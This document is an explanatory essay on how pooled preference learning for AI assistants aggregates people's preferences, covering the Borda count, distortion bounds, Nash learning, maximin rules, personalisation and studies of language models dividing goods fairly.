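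Training can then lower users' average utility. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B, average utility is 0.74 before training. At a sensitivity of 10, A's score ends up 0.11 higher than B's. With a k of 20, the assistant then gives A 91% of the time, and average utility falls to 0.63.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a similar case in which one response is slightly better than the alternative for 70% of users and much worse for 30%. Pooled fitting favours that response no matter how much the 30% dislike it. The paper also shows, for a simplified model, that pooled fitting recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, with less weight on people who choose more consistently. In that model, as someone's preferences get stronger, their influence eventually shrinks towards zero.

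All of this makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same sensitivity. Suppose the majority's sensitivity is 10 but the minority's is only 1 because they read the responses carelessly. A's share of the comparisons rises to 64%, because careless people look the same in the data as people who don't care much. The method in effect uses the consistency of people's choices as the common unit for their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people make systematic errors as well as random ones, for instance when the wording of a choice sways them. The formula does not account for the systematic ones. Consistency is probably some evidence of how much people care, but it seems a poor basis for comparing Ann's gain with Ben's loss.

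Halpern and colleagues report that many developers record only which response the majority preferred in each pair and treat minority preferences as noise. In the example, they would record A's 53% majority as if it were unanimous.

### Average rank instead of average utility

With more than two responses, pooled fitting maximises the Borda count, which comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against randomly chosen rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled fitting ranks responses by their Borda counts, assuming unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The underlying mathematics is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo,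 and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. So at the best fit, the scores predict each response's overall share of wins exactly. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted share, so it also has a higher actual share.

If there is no noise, a person's contribution to a response's Borda count depends only on where that person ranks the response. The reward model therefore averages people's rankings, and it makes no difference whether someone's second choice is nearly as good as their first or nearly worthless.

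This makes the result depend on which other responses people happened to compare. Add a third response, C, which is a clumsier version of B, worth 0.7 to the 60% and 0.9 to the 40%. The majority rank the three A, B, C, and the minority rank them B, C, A. If we count the share of the other two responses that each one beats, the Borda counts are:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- B: 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7
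- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.2

B now has the highest count, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If the third response had instead been a clumsier version of A, which everyone likes slightly less than A, then A's count would have been 0.8 and B's only 0.4. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which produce many near-duplicates of the same answer. The assistant's behaviour could depend on how many paraphrases of each answer were in the sample.

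Some developers first take the majority's preference on each pair of responses, which leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so A comes first under Copeland's rule even when C is a version of B. The Borda count is closer to average utility in this case. It generally favours compromises that most people find acceptable over responses that divide opinion, though critics say this rewards blandness.

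Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which pooling people's preferences harms a minority. A company trains an assistant that advises students on getting into college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the company ends up training the assistant to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

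Pooling people's preferences can still produce scores that rank responses by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does if the differences between each person's utility for a response and the average for that response are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. The example doesn't meet this condition because A divides people far more than B does.

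They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind, however many there are. In the example, if the 40% had found A worth 0.9 instead of 0, A would have had the higher average, 0.96 against 0.88. But they would still have preferred B, so without noise the comparisons would have been the same.

Aouad and colleagues propose a way round this for some populations. They look for scores that put the chosen response ahead as often as possible, without trying to predict the exact proportions. This gives the right ranking if people's differences from the average are symmetrical, with each person above the average matched by another equally far below it. In a test on simulated people based on real ones, their method's rankings differed from the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard fitting. But the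 preferences in the example aren't symmetrical, because the majority's preference for A over B is 0.48 above the mean difference and the minority's is 0.72 below it. At a sensitivity of 10, this method would still choose A.

Giving less weight to strong preferences may sometimes be good. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the utility monster is the limiting case. Under the Borda count, the most one person can do for an option is rank it first. But this limit also means that someone in desperate need gets no extra weight.

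The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie about their rankings. In the example with C, the majority prefers A, but B wins. If the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's count falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody benefits from lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Choosing between A and B this way gives A 60% of the time, for an average utility of 0.71, which is better than always giving A but well below the 0.88 from always giving B.

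### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by dividing the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. They call a method's worst-case ratio its distortion. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost. In the example, an assistant that always gives A has a ratio of 0.88/0.60, or about 1.47.

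They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same sensitivity s for everyone, and that the number of annotators is unlimited. If each annotator makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

D is 1.08 when s is 1 and 5 when s is 10. If people choose their favourite response over their least favourite 99% of the time, s is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34, so the best possible method can guarantee only 43% of the highest achievable average.

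To see where the limit comes from, suppose there are very many possible responses and s is 4.6. About 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group chooses the special response over another 99% of the time and the second group 39% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall, as does every other response. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but the pooled comparisons don't distinguish it from them, so a developer could find it only by luck.

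Asking each annotator several questions could help in principle, because the answers of someone who loves the special response would show that they are indifferent among the rest. But the limit still applies to pooled fitting, which ignores who gave which answers.

Pooled training does worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most D² when there is no penalty for changing the assistant's behaviour. If choices are also nearly noiseless, the distortion is at least about s, which is roughly twice D. With the penalty, or with a strict cap on how much the behaviour can change, the distortion can grow exponentially with s.

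They prove the exponential result with a rather contrived population. A version of it with a sensitivity of 10 has three responses:

| Response | Worth to 2 users in 10,000 | Worth to everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| R | 0 | 1 | Almost 1 |

P and Q both nearly always lose to R, but Q wins slightly more often because of the two enthusiasts. If annotators compare P and Q with R tens of thousands of times for each time they compare them with each other, Q gets a higher score than P. If the assistant also almost never gave R before training, and the developer doesn't let it change enough to start doing so, training makes it give Q rather than P, even though Q's average utility is 500 times lower.

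In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the assistant gave before training. They analyse a version of the method that caps the scores. Without a mismatch, its distortion grows only in proportion to s, and no method can guarantee better than that by more than a constant factor. In a typical case with a mismatch, the loss also grows in proportion to the logarithm of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This result favours pooled training, because developers can avoid the mismatch by asking people to compare responses that the assistant already gives. But a guarantee proportional to s is still weak when people's choices are nearly noiseless.

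Another method, Nash learning, achieves the best possible guarantee whether or not there is a mismatch. The developer imagines a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins a round if a random user prefers the response from that player's policy. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, and it does this without giving responses scores. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes the three. The method is named after John Nash's idea of equilibrium in games and is unrelated to the Nash rule of maximising the product of people's gains.

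Nash learning also chooses A over B when the sensitivity is 10, because A wins 53% of the comparisons. The resulting ratio of 1.47 is far below the worst case of 5. The method's guarantee limits how much average utility it can lose, but doesn't ensure that it chooses the response with the highest average.

Unlike ranking by the average, these ratios also require a meaningful zero for utility. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for both responses, B's average is still 0.28 higher than A's, but the ratio falls from 1.47 to 1.18. "Half of the best achievable utility" is therefore hard to interpret unless zero represents something specific, such as the value of getting no answer.

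The same problems affect public rankings of AI systems. Chatbot Arena shows people responses from two anonymous models, asks which they prefer, and ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pooled choices. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The ranking can also depend on which pairs people see, which concerns them because the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

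### Protecting the worst-off group

If a developer knew the utilities in the example, different rules would lead to different policies. We can treat the 60% and the 40% as two groups and calculate what each can expect:

| Policy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (pooled training or Nash learning at a sensitivity of 10, with no penalty) | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
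| Random dictatorship | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Highest minimum for any group | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always B (highest average, or highest product of utilities) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.88 |
| A for the 60% and B for the 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To maximise the minimum, the assistant gives B five times out of six. This lowers average utility by 0.05 compared with always giving B, and the minority loses more than the majority gains. Maximising the minimum protects the majority here, because they are the worse-off group under the policy with the highest average. The Nash rule gives the same result as average utilitarianism in this case.

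Gölz and colleagues describe several proposals for applying the minimum rule, including one called MaxMin-RLHF. These proposals sort annotators into clusters with similar preferences, fit a separate reward model to each cluster, and train the assistant to raise the lowest of the clusters' rewards. But comparisons show only differences in utility, and identifying the worst-off cluster also requires comparing levels. Suppose we add 0.5 to both of the majority's utilities. Their choices stay the same, but the minority is now always worse off, and the rule requires giving everyone B. Whoever sets the zero for each cluster's scores therefore decides which cluster the rule protects.

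Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea that doesn't need clusters. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, to reflect disagreement in the data, and they judge each response by the bottom of its range. That is 0 for A and 0.8 for B, so B wins. They used a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time, and the best version of the cautious method did so 13% of the time. On ordinary prompts, the cautious method matched annotators' judgments of which response was more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model, which is a small loss given that it roughly halved the errors. However, the conflict was between two standards for judging responses,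 so the test doesn't show how well the method would protect a minority of users.

### Giving different people different responses

The last row of the table shows why personalisation is attractive. If the assistant can tell who wants what, it can give A to the majority without taking anything from the minority. Average utility then rises to 1, which no single policy for everyone could achieve.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a training method for assistants that know something about their users, such as their settings or earlier conversations. The developer lists groups in advance, and these may overlap, so one person could be both a parent and a coffee expert. The method learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and it aims to ensure that no group would, on average, much prefer any single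 policy to it. As the amount of data grows, each group gets the same guarantee D that Nash learning gives the whole population. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on changing the assistant allows that response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each person's ratings served as their utilities, but the learning methods saw only one simulated comparison per person. Brodkey and colleagues then used other people's ratings to calculate the distortion for six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and expertise. They ran a similar test on six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated while playing sixteen different kinds of person. In both tests the simulated choices had no noise except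 in breaking ties. The average distortion for whichever group fared worst was:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Policy based on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Their own method, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-served group was better off when everyone got a random coffee than under the methods that used one policy for the whole population. Both methods raised average welfare across the population but lowered welfare for several groups. Choosing at random did much worse in the other test, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

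These results suggest that personalisation can avoid much of the loss, but the tests are small. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, and they describe both studies as exploratory. They also treat a point on one person's rating scale as worth the same as a point on another's. When they made the simulated choices very noisy (a sensitivity of ½), one version of the personalised policy did slightly worse on coffee than choosing at random.

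Personalisation needs more data, because each group has to supply enough comparisons of its own. Reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users requires roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population. Adding more groups of the same size requires few extra comparisons. The assistant also needs information about which groups people belong to, which some users may not want to reveal.

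It also works only if the response one user gets doesn't affect anyone else. Ann's coffee makes no difference to Ben, but if both ask an assistant to help them get the same flat, giving each the response they like best doesn't resolve the conflict. People who never use the assistant have no say, even though its responses may harm them. Even when training succeeds, the average it maximises is taken over annotators, and Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from a small sample of annotators to a much broader population.

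### Language models as judges of who gets what

People can also ask a language model to divide something between others. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on sharing out goods that can't be split, sometimes with money to even things out. It compared their answers with a number of standards. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and equitable if everyone values their own share equally. If Ann values her share at 9, Ben values his at 4, and neither wants to swap, the division is envy-free but not equitable.

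In earlier experiments, people's judgements of fairness often depended more on whether a division was equitable than on whether it was envy-free. The models more often chose envy-free divisions and tolerated large inequalities. When fairness conflicted with efficiency, they tended to choose efficiency, and the study describes them as "stubborn welfare-maximizer agents" unless explicitly asked to be fair. GPT-4o was partly an exception. It was better than the others at using money to make divisions fair, and its answers were closer to people's when it could choose from a list.

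This is the closest thing to evidence that language models divide things as average utilitarians would. But the models are from 2024, and newer ones may answer differently. The tendency is also easy to override by asking for fairness. It may reflect how models interpret a request to divide things more than any settled view of what is best.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has language models make such decisions. In each of 63 cases, one model distributes resources over many rounds to smaller models with different abilities. After each round it learns how efficient and how equal the results have been. The benchmark measures efficiency by the return on the resources, and equality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. These two measures capture the conflict between giving resources to whoever uses them best and sharing them evenly. But a high efficiency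 score doesn't show that a model would maximise average welfare among people, because it might get the highest return by giving most of the work to the ablest recipient, without making anyone's life go better.

A model's answers about who should get what don't show how its training combined people's preferences. If most annotators prefer responses that help the worst-off person first, pooled training will teach an assistant to recommend maximin, even though the training ignores how strongly the other annotators disagree.
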